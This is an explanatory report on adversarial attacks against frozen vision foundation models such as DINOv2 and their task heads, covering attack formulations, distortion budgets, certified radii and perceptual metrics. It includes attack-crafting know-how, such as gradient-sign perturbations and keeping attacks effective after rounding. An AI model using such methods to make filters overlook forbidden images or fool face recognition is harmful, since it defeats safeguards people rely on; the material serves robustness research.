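# Adversarial Attacks on Frozen Vision Foundation Models and Their Task Heads: Task Loss, Perceptual Distance and Distortion Budget

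## What are a frozen backbone, a task head and an adversarial example?

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the system return a wrong result, while a person looking at the image notices little or nothing. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2013, at first mostly on networks trained end to end for a single task. Many current systems are instead built on a vision foundation model, a large image encoder pretrained on a broad collection of images, whose output serves many tasks. The builder of such a system downloads the encoder, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains only a small add-on for the task at hand. The encoder is called the frozen backbone, and the add-on is called the task head.

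The backbone is a function f that turns an image x into a feature z = f(x), which is a list of numbers. The head g turns the feature into a task result c = g(f(x)). For a classifier, c is a class such as "bus". For segmentation, which labels every pixel, c is a map the size of the image.

### One image through the system

Most vision foundation models are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. A convenient example is ViT-S/14, the smallest of the *DINOv2* models from Meta's AI laboratory (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which appears in many attack experiments.

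The input in this example is a photograph of a bus, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The model cuts it into square patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P, so this one yields 256, in 16 rows of 16. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 384 numbers. The model adds to this a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. It also puts one more vector, the class token, in front of the 256 patch vectors. The class token is the same for every image at this point.

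These 257 vectors, or tokens, pass through 12 blocks. Each block begins with self-attention, in which every token receives a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their content. A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token rather than replacing it.

The output is again 257 vectors of 384 numbers. The class token started with no information about the bus, so everything it now holds about the image came through attention. It serves as a summary of the whole image, while each patch token describes its own small square in the context of the rest. Because attention spans the whole image from the first block on, changing the pixels in one corner can alter the class token and all the patch tokens.

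The simplest head is one linear layer on the class token. For each class i it has a weight vector w_i and an offset b_i, and it computes a raw score, the logit:

z_i = w_i · z + b_i

(Without a subscript, z is the feature; with one, it is a logit.) The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for bus, train and car are 5, 3 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the system predicts "bus". Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the system always predicts the class with the largest logit. If an attacker lowers the bus logit by 1 and raises the train logit by 1.5, the logits become 4 and 4.5, and the system predicts "train".

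For the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, such a head has 20 × 384 weights and 20 offsets, or 7,700 parameters, compared with about 21 million in the backbone. Oquab and colleagues also tried variants that join the class token to the average of the patch tokens, or that use the last four blocks instead of only the last. For segmentation, they applied a linear layer to every patch token. This produces a coarse grid of logits, 16 × 16 in the example. The system enlarges the grid to the full size of the image, then assigns each pixel its highest-scoring class. A classifier and a segmenter can therefore share one pass through the backbone but depend on different tokens.

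### Why builders leave the backbone alone

The most obvious reason to freeze a backbone is to save compute. Oquab and colleagues estimate that pretraining their largest DINOv2 model took about 22,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, which means training all its weights further on that thousand-class benchmark, took about 1,000 and raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%. Some users may want the extra two points, but the frozen version is already good, and a linear head takes very little compute to train. The backbone has to process each batch of images only once, and any number of heads can share the output. Oquab and colleagues trained 52 linear classifiers side by side in this way to pick the best settings.

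The accuracy lost by freezing has also shrunk. On ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark, a frozen DINOv2 with a large trained decoder reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 60.2% in 2023, compared with 62.9% for the best system at the time. mIoU is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. Two years later, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, reported 63.0% with a frozen backbone of 7 billion parameters, ahead of specialised fine-tuned systems. They also stress that a single pass through the encoder can feed several tasks, which saves computation at run time and matters most on small devices. With encoders of this size, the head is almost negligible in size. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes an X-ray classifier in which only the head was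 trainable, with about 2.1 million parameters, or some 0.03% of the whole.

Systems that combine images with text have a further reason to keep the backbone frozen. PaliGemma, for example, feeds the output of an image encoder called SigLIP into a language model, and training the pair together aligned them. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dithering Defense* that fine-tuning the encoder afterwards risks breaking that alignment. They also point out that sharing a backbone makes it a single point of failure, because a change to the image that disrupts its features reaches every head that uses them.

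Freezing is common but not universal. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark on dental images, compares it with two other widely used ways of adapting DINOv3: full fine-tuning and LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices inside the network's layers. With either method, the deployed encoder no longer computes exactly the same function as the public one. This makes an attack harder for someone who has only the public encoder, an obstacle that doesn't exist when the backbone is frozen.

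### What the attacker can know

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions of white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the predictions.

White-box access is so valuable because it provides gradients. "Frozen" means that training leaves the weights unchanged. It does not prevent anyone from computing how the output would respond to a change in the pixels. For a linear head this is easy to write down. The gap between the bus and the train logit is

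z_bus − z_train = (w_bus − w_train) · f(x) + (b_bus − b_train)

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

J(x)ᵀ (w_bus − w_train)

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the backbone, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. Everything difficult in this expression sits in J(x), and anybody who holds the backbone's weights can compute the product by ordinary backpropagation. The head contributes a single direction, 384 numbers long in the case of ViT-S/14.

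White-box access to the backbone is usually a realistic assumption. Meta released the DINOv2 models and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on white-box attacks because the vast majority of foundation models are open-source. The head, however, may be private, since a company can train it on its own data and never release it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses the term grey-box for cases where the attacker has the public backbone but only part of the information about the finished system. Such an attacker can still mount a feature attack, which uses only the backbone and pushes the features away from their original values. Some heads are also public, and Belousov and colleagues used those that Meta had published alongside DINOv2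 where these existed.

### Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label t, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign t to x + r while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In their best-known illustration, the network classified a row of unrelated photographs as ostriches after such changes.

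One of their experiments already used a frozen backbone with a task head. They trained a car detector on the last-layer features of a large network that had learned from YouTube images, without fine-tuning the network. They then altered photographs of cars until the detector missed the cars.

Another experiment showed that these changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

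Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that requires only a weighted sum. Suppose a score is w · x, where x has n entries and the weights have average size m. Shifting every entry by ε in the direction that its weight favours raises the score by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of entries even though each one changes by only ε. A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. If the weights all have size 0.01, shifting each value by 1/255, or one brightness step, raises the score by about 5.9. If the shifts have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

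From this came a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient and one step:

x_a = x_o − ε · sign(∇_x L_c)

Here x_o is the original image, x_a is the altered image, and L_c is a task loss, which measures how well the system still performs. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the step as an increase in the training loss. This report reverses the sign here and in every later formula whose source maximises, so that the attacker always minimises. On ImageNet photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a network called GoogLeNet with an ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. On handwritten digits, where ε = 0.25 still leaves the image readable, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images.

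The two papers also illustrate the two forms an attack can take. The ostrich attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and succeeds only if the system gives that answer. The fast gradient sign method, as written above, is untargeted, so any wrong answer will do. If c_o = g(f(x_o)) is the system's result on the original image, an untargeted attack on a classifier needs g(f(x_a)) ≠ c_o, and a targeted one needs g(f(x_a)) = t for a chosen t ≠ c_o. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, but the reverse holds only when there are two classes. An untargeted attack is enough to make a filter overlook a forbidden picture, while making a face recognition system report one particular person requires a targeted attack.

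The reference point c_o is the system's own output, so the attacker doesn't need correct labels. This output may differ from the truth.

### Robustness and security

A system can handle badly degraded images and still fail completely under attack. Pulfer and colleagues define robustness as the ability to give reliable results under ordinary degradation, such as compression, blurring or rotation, and security as the ability to do so when somebody alters the image to change the result.

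They measured both on one system, a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S backbone with one head for classification and one for segmentation, each trained on Pascal VOC. The attacks were task-specific, meaning they used the head and its task loss. They had to keep the image at a PSNR of about 40 dB, a root-mean-square change of roughly 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

| Change to the image | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
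|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 96.3 | 81.3 |
| Blur | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Reduction to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 | 61.3 |
| Rotation by 90° | 88.5 | 65.7 |
| Vertical flip | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| Task-specific attack, 40 dB | 0.0 | 11.8 |

The last row combines two attacks, one on each head. Compression that discards much of the fine detail lowers classification accuracy by half a point, whereas the attack leaves no image correctly classified. For segmentation, turning a picture upside down lowers mIoU by 20 points, so "robust" overstates that result, and the attack lowers the score to 11.8 rather than zero. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 9.2 for the segmentation attack on this backbone, but the difference is small compared with the starting score of 81.4.

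The weighted-sum argument helps explain the contrast. JPEG artefacts and blur don't depend on the head's weights, so most of their effect on a score cancels out. The attacker computes the pattern in which the small contributions add up. Passing any number of tests with ordinary degradation is therefore very little evidence that a system is secure.

The result has held up in newer measurements. Belousov and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, attacked the same backbone in 2026, changing no pixel value by more than 3 steps in 255. Accuracy on Pascal VOC fell from 94.89% to 0.00%, and segmentation fell from 79.26 to 10.50 mIoU. They call the property they tested "adversarial robustness", the more common name for what the 2025 paper calls security. The usual measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly after the attack.

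Models trained with labels are also vulnerable, so these encoders' self-supervised training, which uses images without labels, is not to blame. Rando and colleagues tested DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, in 2022. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the small DINO model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.8% to 0.0%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer trained with labels from 80.2% to 0.7%, and that of an older convolutional network from 75.7% to 0.1%.

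## How do two losses and a budget define the attack?

Two loss functions and one number are enough to define an attack on a system with backbone f and task head g. Pulfer and colleagues state the problem in a form that fits any head. The distortion loss L_x(x; x_o) measures the perceptual distance between a candidate image x and the original image x_o. The task loss L_c(c; c_o) compares the system's result for the candidate, c = g(f(x)), with its result for the original, c_o = g(f(x_o)). The attacker looks for the image x_a that solves this problem:

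minimise L_c(g(f(x)); c_o) over all images x with L_x(x; x_o) ≤ ε

The distortion budget ε is the largest distance the attacker allows. In each loss, the quantity before the semicolon changes during the search and the one after it stays fixed. The weights of f and g also stay fixed, so the image is the only unknown. Its pixel values must remain valid, which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) write as a separate constraint in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, with every value between 0 and 1.

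A simple choice of L_x is the largest change to any single pixel value. For classifiers, Pulfer and colleagues give the probability margin as an example of L_c:

L_c = p(c_o | x) − max over c ≠ c_o of p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the system assigns to class c. If a photograph gets 0.867 for bus, 0.117 for train and 0.016 for car, the loss is 0.867 − 0.117 = 0.75. The loss is positive while the system keeps its original answer and turns negative once another class has a higher probability, so the attacker tries to lower it. Pulfer and colleagues describe L_c in words as gauging how the result differs from c_o, which suggests a loss that rises as the attack takes effect, but in their formula it falls.

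To attack a segmenter or a depth estimator instead, the attacker replaces L_c and keeps the rest of the problem as it is.

### The system's own answer as the reference

The reference c_o is the system's own answer for the clean image, even if that answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues use the true label instead, and both conventions are common. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example. "Prediction change" means that the system's answer for the altered image differs from its answer for the clean image. "Corrupted instance" means that the answer for the altered image differs from the clean image's true class. "Error region" means that this answer differs from the altered image's own true class, which researchers can rarely check because nobody has labelled the altered image.

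For most images, the choice between the prediction-change and error-region definitions makes no difference. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that the two coincide if the altered image still looks the same to a person and the system was right about the original. They differ when the system's prediction on the original image is already wrong.

Suppose the system labels a photograph of a bus "train". If the true label is the reference, the margin is negative before the attack, so the smallest successful change is zero. If c_o is the reference, the attacker has to move the system away from "train", and the easiest class to reach may well be "bus". The attack would then count as a success even though it corrected the mistake. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) studies attackers who correct mistakes on purpose, to make a flawed model look good during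 verification. It reports that the images they need, which it calls hypocritical examples, are easy to find.

This can affect reported scores. The DINOv2 classifier that Pulfer and colleagues attacked got 3.7% of the Pascal VOC images wrong before the attack. An attack defined by c_o could change every prediction and still leave accuracy as high as 3.7%, if it moved all the misclassified images to their correct class. The measured accuracy after the attack was 0.0%, so either these images moved to another wrong class or the attack code used the true labels.

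Researchers can avoid the problem by counting only images that the system initially classified correctly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness training, does this when measuring robustness to random noise. Because a system that keeps a wrong answer under noise is only "robustly wrong", *PRBench* corrects an earlier method's code, which also counted misclassified images.

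### The reverse problem

An attacker can also fix the damage and look for the least visible way to cause it:

minimise L_x(x; x_o) over all images x with L_c(g(f(x)); c_o) ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the highest task loss that counts as a successful attack. When the loss is a margin, τ = 0 requires another class to at least tie for the highest score, and a slightly negative τ requires it to lead clearly. The problem with τ is the minimum-distortion form of the attack, and the problem with ε is the budget form. The minimum-distortion form is older. Szegedy and colleagues used it in 2013 to search for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label.

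The two forms contain the same information. Let v(ε) be the lowest task loss that any image within the budget ε reaches, and let d(τ) be the smallest distortion at which any image reaches the threshold τ. Then

v(ε) ≤ τ exactly when d(τ) ≤ ε

The conditions v(ε) ≤ τ and d(τ) ≤ ε are equivalent because each means that some image has distortion at most ε and task loss at most τ. If v(ε) ≤ τ, the image with the lowest task loss within the budget meets both limits, so the smallest distortion that reaches τ is at most ε. If d(τ) ≤ ε, the least distorted image that reaches τ meets both limits, so the lowest task loss within the budget is at most τ.

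The argument assumes that each minimum exists, meaning that some image attains it. For stored 8-bit images, this holds whenever at least one image satisfies the constraint, because there are finitely many such images. The budget form always has a solution, since the original image has zero distortion. The minimum-distortion form has no solution if no image brings the loss down to τ, in which case d(τ) is infinite.

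### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, its margin is 0.7, and the margin is linear nearby with gradient (3, −4). A change of δ₁ to one pixel and δ₂ to the other gives

L_c = 0.7 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

We measure distortion by the largest change to either pixel, known as the max-norm. The attacker lowers the margin most by darkening the first pixel by ε and brightening the second by ε, which reduces it by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. So v(ε) = 0.7 − 7ε. The attack fails with a budget of 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.35, but succeeds with a budget of 0.12, which gives −0.14. Solving for the budget that brings the margin to τ gives d(τ) = (0.7 − τ)/7, so the smallest change that brings the margin to zero is 0.7/7 = 0.1.

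With Euclidean distance, the best change points directly opposite the gradient, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The smallest change is now 0.7/5 = 0.14, made up of −0.084 on the first pixel and +0.112 on the second. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) includes the general rule as a lemma. The attacker divides the margin by the sum of the absolute gradient entries for the max-norm, and by the gradient's length for Euclidean distance. If the budget limits the total change over all pixels, the divisor is the largest absolute entry, here 4, and the attacker changes only the second pixel, by 0.175.

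The range of valid pixel values can limit the attack. If the second pixel is already at full brightness, the attacker cannot raise it and must change only the first, by 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23.

The same calculation gives a first estimate for a real system if (3, −4) is replaced with the pixel gradient of the difference between the bus and train logits. The estimate is accurate only where the network is close to linear, so practical attacks recompute the gradient after every small step.

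### When the two forms are exact inverses

In the example, v and d are inverse functions: a budget of 0.12 leads to a margin of −0.14, and a threshold of −0.14 leads back to 0.12. Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander (2012) prove in *Variational properties of value functions* that if every best image at budget ε uses the whole budget, then d(v(ε)) = ε and the two problems have the same solutions. The theorem doesn't require convexity, so it covers neural networks. An ancient example of such a pair is Queen Dido's problem, which is to find the largest area that a curve of given length can enclose, and its counterpart, which is to find the shortest curve around a given area.

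The condition fails where extra budget brings no benefit. Suppose the margin reaches its minimum of −0.9 at a budget of 0.3. A budget of 0.5 also gives −0.9, but the smallest distortion that reaches a threshold of −0.9 is still 0.3. *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (2020) stresses the same condition and includes a one-variable problem in which the inverse relation fails. The statement with the two inequalities still holds in such cases, but a solver for the budget form may return an image with distortion 0.5 when 0.3 would have been enough.

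Researchers use the equivalence to turn one kind of attack into the other. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, looked for the smallest successful distortion even for attacks that accept only a fixed budget. It ran each of these attacks at a series of budgets, first to bracket the smallest budget that worked and then to narrow the range by binary search. The 10 search steps shared 2,000 queries to the model.

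### Why a weighted sum is not equivalent

Pulfer and colleagues call the minimum-distortion form "the dual problem", but in optimisation "dual" usually refers to the Lagrangian dual, which is a different problem. The Lagrangian dual of the budget problem minimises L_c + λ(L_x − ε) over all images for a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, then chooses the λ that makes this minimum as large as possible. The resulting value never exceeds v(ε) but can be well below it. The minimum-distortion form only exchanges the objective and the constraint, so it has no multiplier and no such gap. It describes the same trade-off curve, with distortion as a function of task loss.

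A related method minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, L_c + λL_x, with no constraint except valid pixel values. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trace this relaxation to Szegedy and colleagues, who adopted it because the constrained problem is hard to solve directly. It can miss solutions that both constrained forms find. Suppose that only three images are available, with distortion in brightness steps:

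| Image | Distortion | Margin | Sum at λ = 0.2 | Sum at λ = 0.4 | Sum at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| C | 4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

With a budget of 3 steps, the attacker picks image B and succeeds. Minimizing the weighted sum never yields B, because B has a lower sum than the original only if λ is below about 0.27, and a lower sum than C only if λ is above 0.8. As λ falls, the minimizer switches from the original to C, which exceeds the budget. The Lagrangian dual at ε = 3 has the value −0.5, although the best margin within the budget is −0.1.

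A weighted sum can't reach B because B lies above the straight line between the other two points, where the trade-off curve bulges outwards. Engineers face the same difficulty when they balance a structure's stiffness against its volume. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) gives the condition under which a weighted sum recovers every best compromise: the set of attainable loss pairs, together with all worse pairs, has to be convex. Trying more weights doesn't help where the set isn't convex (*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, 2026), but a constraint on one objective can trace the non-convex stretches of the curve as well (*A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization*, 2026).

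Attacks on classifiers can easily produce non-convex curves. Take two classes whose logits respond linearly to the pixels, with a gap of 2 between them. The probability margin starts at 0.76 and falls slowly at first as distortion grows, because softmax is nearly flat when one class dominates. It falls fastest at the decision boundary, so the whole curve up to the boundary bulges outwards. As the weight on distortion decreases, the best image under the weighted sum jumps from the original to one with a margin of about −0.43, which takes roughly 46% more distortion than reaching the boundary.

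The weighted sum is still useful because plain gradient descent can optimize it. But an attacker who wants to meet a stated budget has to search for a suitable weight, and Liang and colleagues warn that such penalty methods don't guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraint.

Pulfer and colleagues give the same two constrained forms for their feature attack, with a loss on the features in place of L_c. They say they prefer the budget form because it allows a fair comparison of attacks at equal distortion, but in the next sentence they describe the attack as solving the minimum-distortion form. This looks like a slip, since their algorithm lowers the feature loss step by step while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of the original, which is the budget form.

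### A distance within which no attack succeeds

A successful attack shows only that d(0) is no larger than the distortion it used. To show that an image is safe up to some distance, one must rule out a successful attack at every image within that distance. A limit on how steeply the margin can fall is enough to do this. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L and starts at m, it is still at least m − Lr after a change of size r, so no attack smaller than m/L succeeds.

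Weng and colleagues prove this for untargeted attacks, with the system's own prediction c_o as the reference. The prediction stays the same for every change δ with

‖δ‖ ≤ min over j ≠ c_o of (z_{c_o} − z_j) / L_j

where the logits are those of the original image and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_{c_o} − z_j. In the two-pixel example the constant is 7 for the max-norm, and the bound of 0.1 is exact because the margin is linear.

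The minimum over classes matters because the runner-up isn't always the easiest class to reach. Suppose "train" trails "bus" by 0.7 with a slope of 7, so the attacker needs a change of 0.1 to reach it. If "car" trails by 0.9 but has a slope of 12, a change of 0.075 is enough.

Other versions of the bound are looser but need fewer constants. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, give each logit its own constant and add the constants for the true class and its competitor. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use a single constant L for the whole output vector. They divide the margin by √2·L for Euclidean distance, and the same formula gives a divisor of 2L for the max-norm.

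A useful L is hard to find for these backbones. Vision transformers rely on dot-product self-attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant, as *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) explains. Limiting the inputs to valid images gives a finite constant, but it may be far too large to help. The 2026 paper on adversarial detection calls numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous. Weng and colleagues sample gradients around an image and use extreme value theory to extrapolate to the steepest one. This scales to large networks but gives only an estimate of L, which will be too low if the sampling misses a steep spot.

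The detection paper also shows that a local estimate can still help detect attacks. If the budget is small and the slope limited, a successful attack cannot give the wrong class a large margin, so a detector can reject inputs with small margins. On one standard network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the detectors rejected every tested attack within the budget, although the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of them.

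### Radius per image or accuracy at one budget

Most robustness evaluations fix one budget and report robust accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that researchers should instead report d(0) for each image, which they call the robustness radius. They found no rigorous justification for the usual budgets, such as 0.03 for the max-norm. The common reason is that the true label should stay the same within the budget, but this would support other values just as well.

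In their measurements on 88 CIFAR-10 images and a network trained to resist attacks, the max-norm radii had a median of 0.025, a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022. Testing at a single budget of 0.03 shows which images the attacker can flip, but not whether an image's radius is 0.001 or 0.029.

Rankings can also depend on the budget. Suppose one network has a radius of 1 on half the images and 5 on the rest, while another has a radius of 3 on all of them. At a budget of 2, the second network has higher robust accuracy, 100% against 50%. At a budget of 4, its robust accuracy falls to 0%, while the first network's stays at 50%. Both results follow from the radii, because robust accuracy at any budget is the share of correctly classified images whose radius exceeds it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) takes the smallest distortion that any attack in a pool finds for each image, then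 plots robustness against distortion. Since different attacks do best on different images, the combined curve can be tighter than that of any single attack.

Liang and colleagues also argue that the radius is more reliable. When the budget is large, a great many altered images may solve the budget form, and different solvers tend to find different kinds. The minimum-distortion form may also have several solutions, but all exact solutions have the same radius. A weak solver overstates the radius, just as it overstates robust accuracy. With total absolute change as the distance, an established attack called FAB found a mean radius of 13.9 on the CIFAR-10 images, while Liang and colleagues' own solver, PWCF, found 12.0.

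To test whether the two forms are equivalent, they estimated radii for 60 images under two less common distances, then ran the budget form at 0.8 and 1.2 times each radius. With perfect solvers, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. They measured 98.3% and 13% under one distance, and 93.3% and 1% under the other. The 13% is due to solver failure, since the earlier search had already found successful adversarial images within that budget.

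The case for reporting radii is strong for classifiers, where τ = 0 is a natural threshold. It is weaker for segmentation or depth, where damage is a matter of degree and any threshold would be as arbitrary as a budget. For those tasks, it is more natural to report the budget form at several values of ε. This also measures how much damage a barely visible change can do, which is what an attacker wants to know in practice.

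### Probability of failure under random changes

In both forms, the attack searches for the worst image within reach. Another approach is to change the image at random and measure how often the system fails. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the true class keeps a positive logit margin under random perturbation. In the two-pixel example, suppose each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.12 and 0.12. An attacker with that budget always succeeds, but only about 1.4% of the random changes bring the margin to zero or below.

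Real networks show the same contrast. In *PRBench*, an ordinarily trained network kept 97.64% of its correct CIFAR-10 predictions under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. *PRBench* describes the probabilistic measure as more practical because many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but an attacker with the gradient uses it to choose the perturbation instead of drawing one at random.

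The two measures can rank defences in opposite orders. On a CIFAR-10 network, the training method from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* achieved 80.6% robustness to the strongest noise tested, compared with 77.0% for conventional adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. Under a PGD attack, which follows the gradient in repeated steps, accuracy was 32.5% with the probabilistic method and 45.8% with the conventional one.

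## How is perceptual distance measured, and how much change does a budget allow?

The distortion loss L_x should measure how different two images look to a person. No known formula does this reliably, so most attacks use the size of the pixel changes instead. Let δ = x − x_o be the change to an image with n colour values, each between 0 and 255. The common measures of its size are:

- the max-norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|;
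- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²);
- the mean squared error, MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / n, whose square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) change;
- the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS), in decibels.

Halving the RMS change raises the PSNR by about 6 dB. PSNR falls as distortion grows, so a budget of 40 dB means that the PSNR must be at least 40 dB. The attacker can impose the same constraint by using the MSE as L_x with ε = 6.5.

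### Why 8/255 and 40 dB are different budgets

A PSNR of 40 dB means that 255/RMS = 100, so the RMS change is 2.55 grey levels. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has n = 150,528 pixel values, the change has a Euclidean norm of 2.55 × √n ≈ 989, or 3.88 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a fixed image size, setting a limit on MSE, PSNR or the Euclidean norm therefore also sets the limit on the other two.

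A max-norm budget limits the largest change to any single value, rather than the RMS change. If no value changes by more than m grey levels, the RMS change is at most m, so the PSNR is at least 20 log₁₀(255/m). Papers usually write these budgets on the 0-to-1 scale, so 8/255 means 8 grey levels.

| Budget | Largest RMS change (grey levels) | Lowest PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm 2/255 | 2 | 42.1 |
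| Max-norm 3/255 | 3 | 38.6 |
| Max-norm 4/255 | 4 | 36.1 |
| Max-norm 8/255 | 8 | 30.1 |
| PSNR 45 dB | 1.43 | 45 |
| PSNR 40 dB | 2.55 | 40 |
| PSNR 35 dB | 4.53 | 35 |

An attack reaches the lowest PSNR its cap m allows only if it changes every value by the full m, as the fast gradient sign method does except where values are clipped. If the changes were spread evenly between −m and m, the RMS change would be m/√3 and the PSNR 4.8 dB higher. Iterative attacks usually fall between these two cases. Belousov and colleagues report that their 3/255 attacks produce images at roughly 40 dB, which means an RMS change of about 85% of the cap.

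So budgets of 8/255 and 40 dB are not equivalent. The 8/255 budget allows an RMS change about three times as large, but the 40 dB budget allows larger changes to single pixels, because PSNR barely limits the change to any one pixel. On a 224 × 224 image, an attacker could turn five black pixels white and still be at 40 dB if all the other pixels stayed the same.

Pulfer and colleagues apply both limits, capping the change to each value at 8/255 and setting a PSNR target of 40 dB for the image. The 40 dB target is much stricter for an attack that spreads its changes widely. Their PSNR formula has 255² in the numerator, although they define pixel values as lying between 0 and 1. With pixel values in that range, 40 dB would require an RMS change of 2.55, which is larger than the whole range, so they presumably computed PSNR on the 0-to-255 scale.

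### Rounding to whole grey levels

The solver treats pixel values as real numbers, but an 8-bit image file stores them as integers. Pulfer and colleagues clip and round each attacked image, save it as a PNG file and load it again before measuring the damage. They note that this can move the distortion slightly off its target.

At 40 dB, rounding pixel values to whole levels lowers the PSNR by only 0.06 dB. Rounding errors spread roughly evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 have a mean square of 1/12, which raises the MSE from 6.50 to about 6.59. Rounding cannot push a change over a max-norm budget that is a whole number of levels. The original pixels are whole numbers, so a change of at most 3 levels is still at most 3 after rounding.

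Rounding matters more for minimum-distortion attacks. If every change is smaller than half a level, which implies a PSNR above 54 dB, rounding restores the original image and removes the attack. Rounding can also make larger changes fail when the attack stops right at the decision boundary. If the margin is locally linear with gradient g, rounding errors e_i shift it by Σ g_i e_i, which is about as likely to be positive as negative, so roughly half of these attacks would fail once saved. An attacker can avoid this by requiring a slightly negative margin and checking the saved file. It also makes sense to round only at the end. With the step size of 0.24 grey levels that Belousov and colleagues use, rounding after every step would cancel each step.

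### Structural similarity

A pixel norm compares each pixel value only with the original value at the same position, so a limit on the norm excludes many changes that people would hardly notice. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples of slightly rotated and shifted photographs that fool a classifier. In both, the Euclidean distance from the original is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43. This corresponds to a PSNR of at most 10.9 dB, which is far outside any usual budget.

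The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an older attempt to do better. It compares the means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_{ox} of the two images within small windows:

SSIM = [(2μ_oμ_x + C₁) / (μ_o² + μ_x² + C₁)] × [(2σ_oσ_x + C₂) / (σ_o² + σ_x² + C₂)] × [(σ_{ox} + C₃) / (σ_oσ_x + C₃)]

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and the constants keep the fractions stable in flat or dark regions. Identical images score 1, so the attacker sets L_x = 1 − SSIM.

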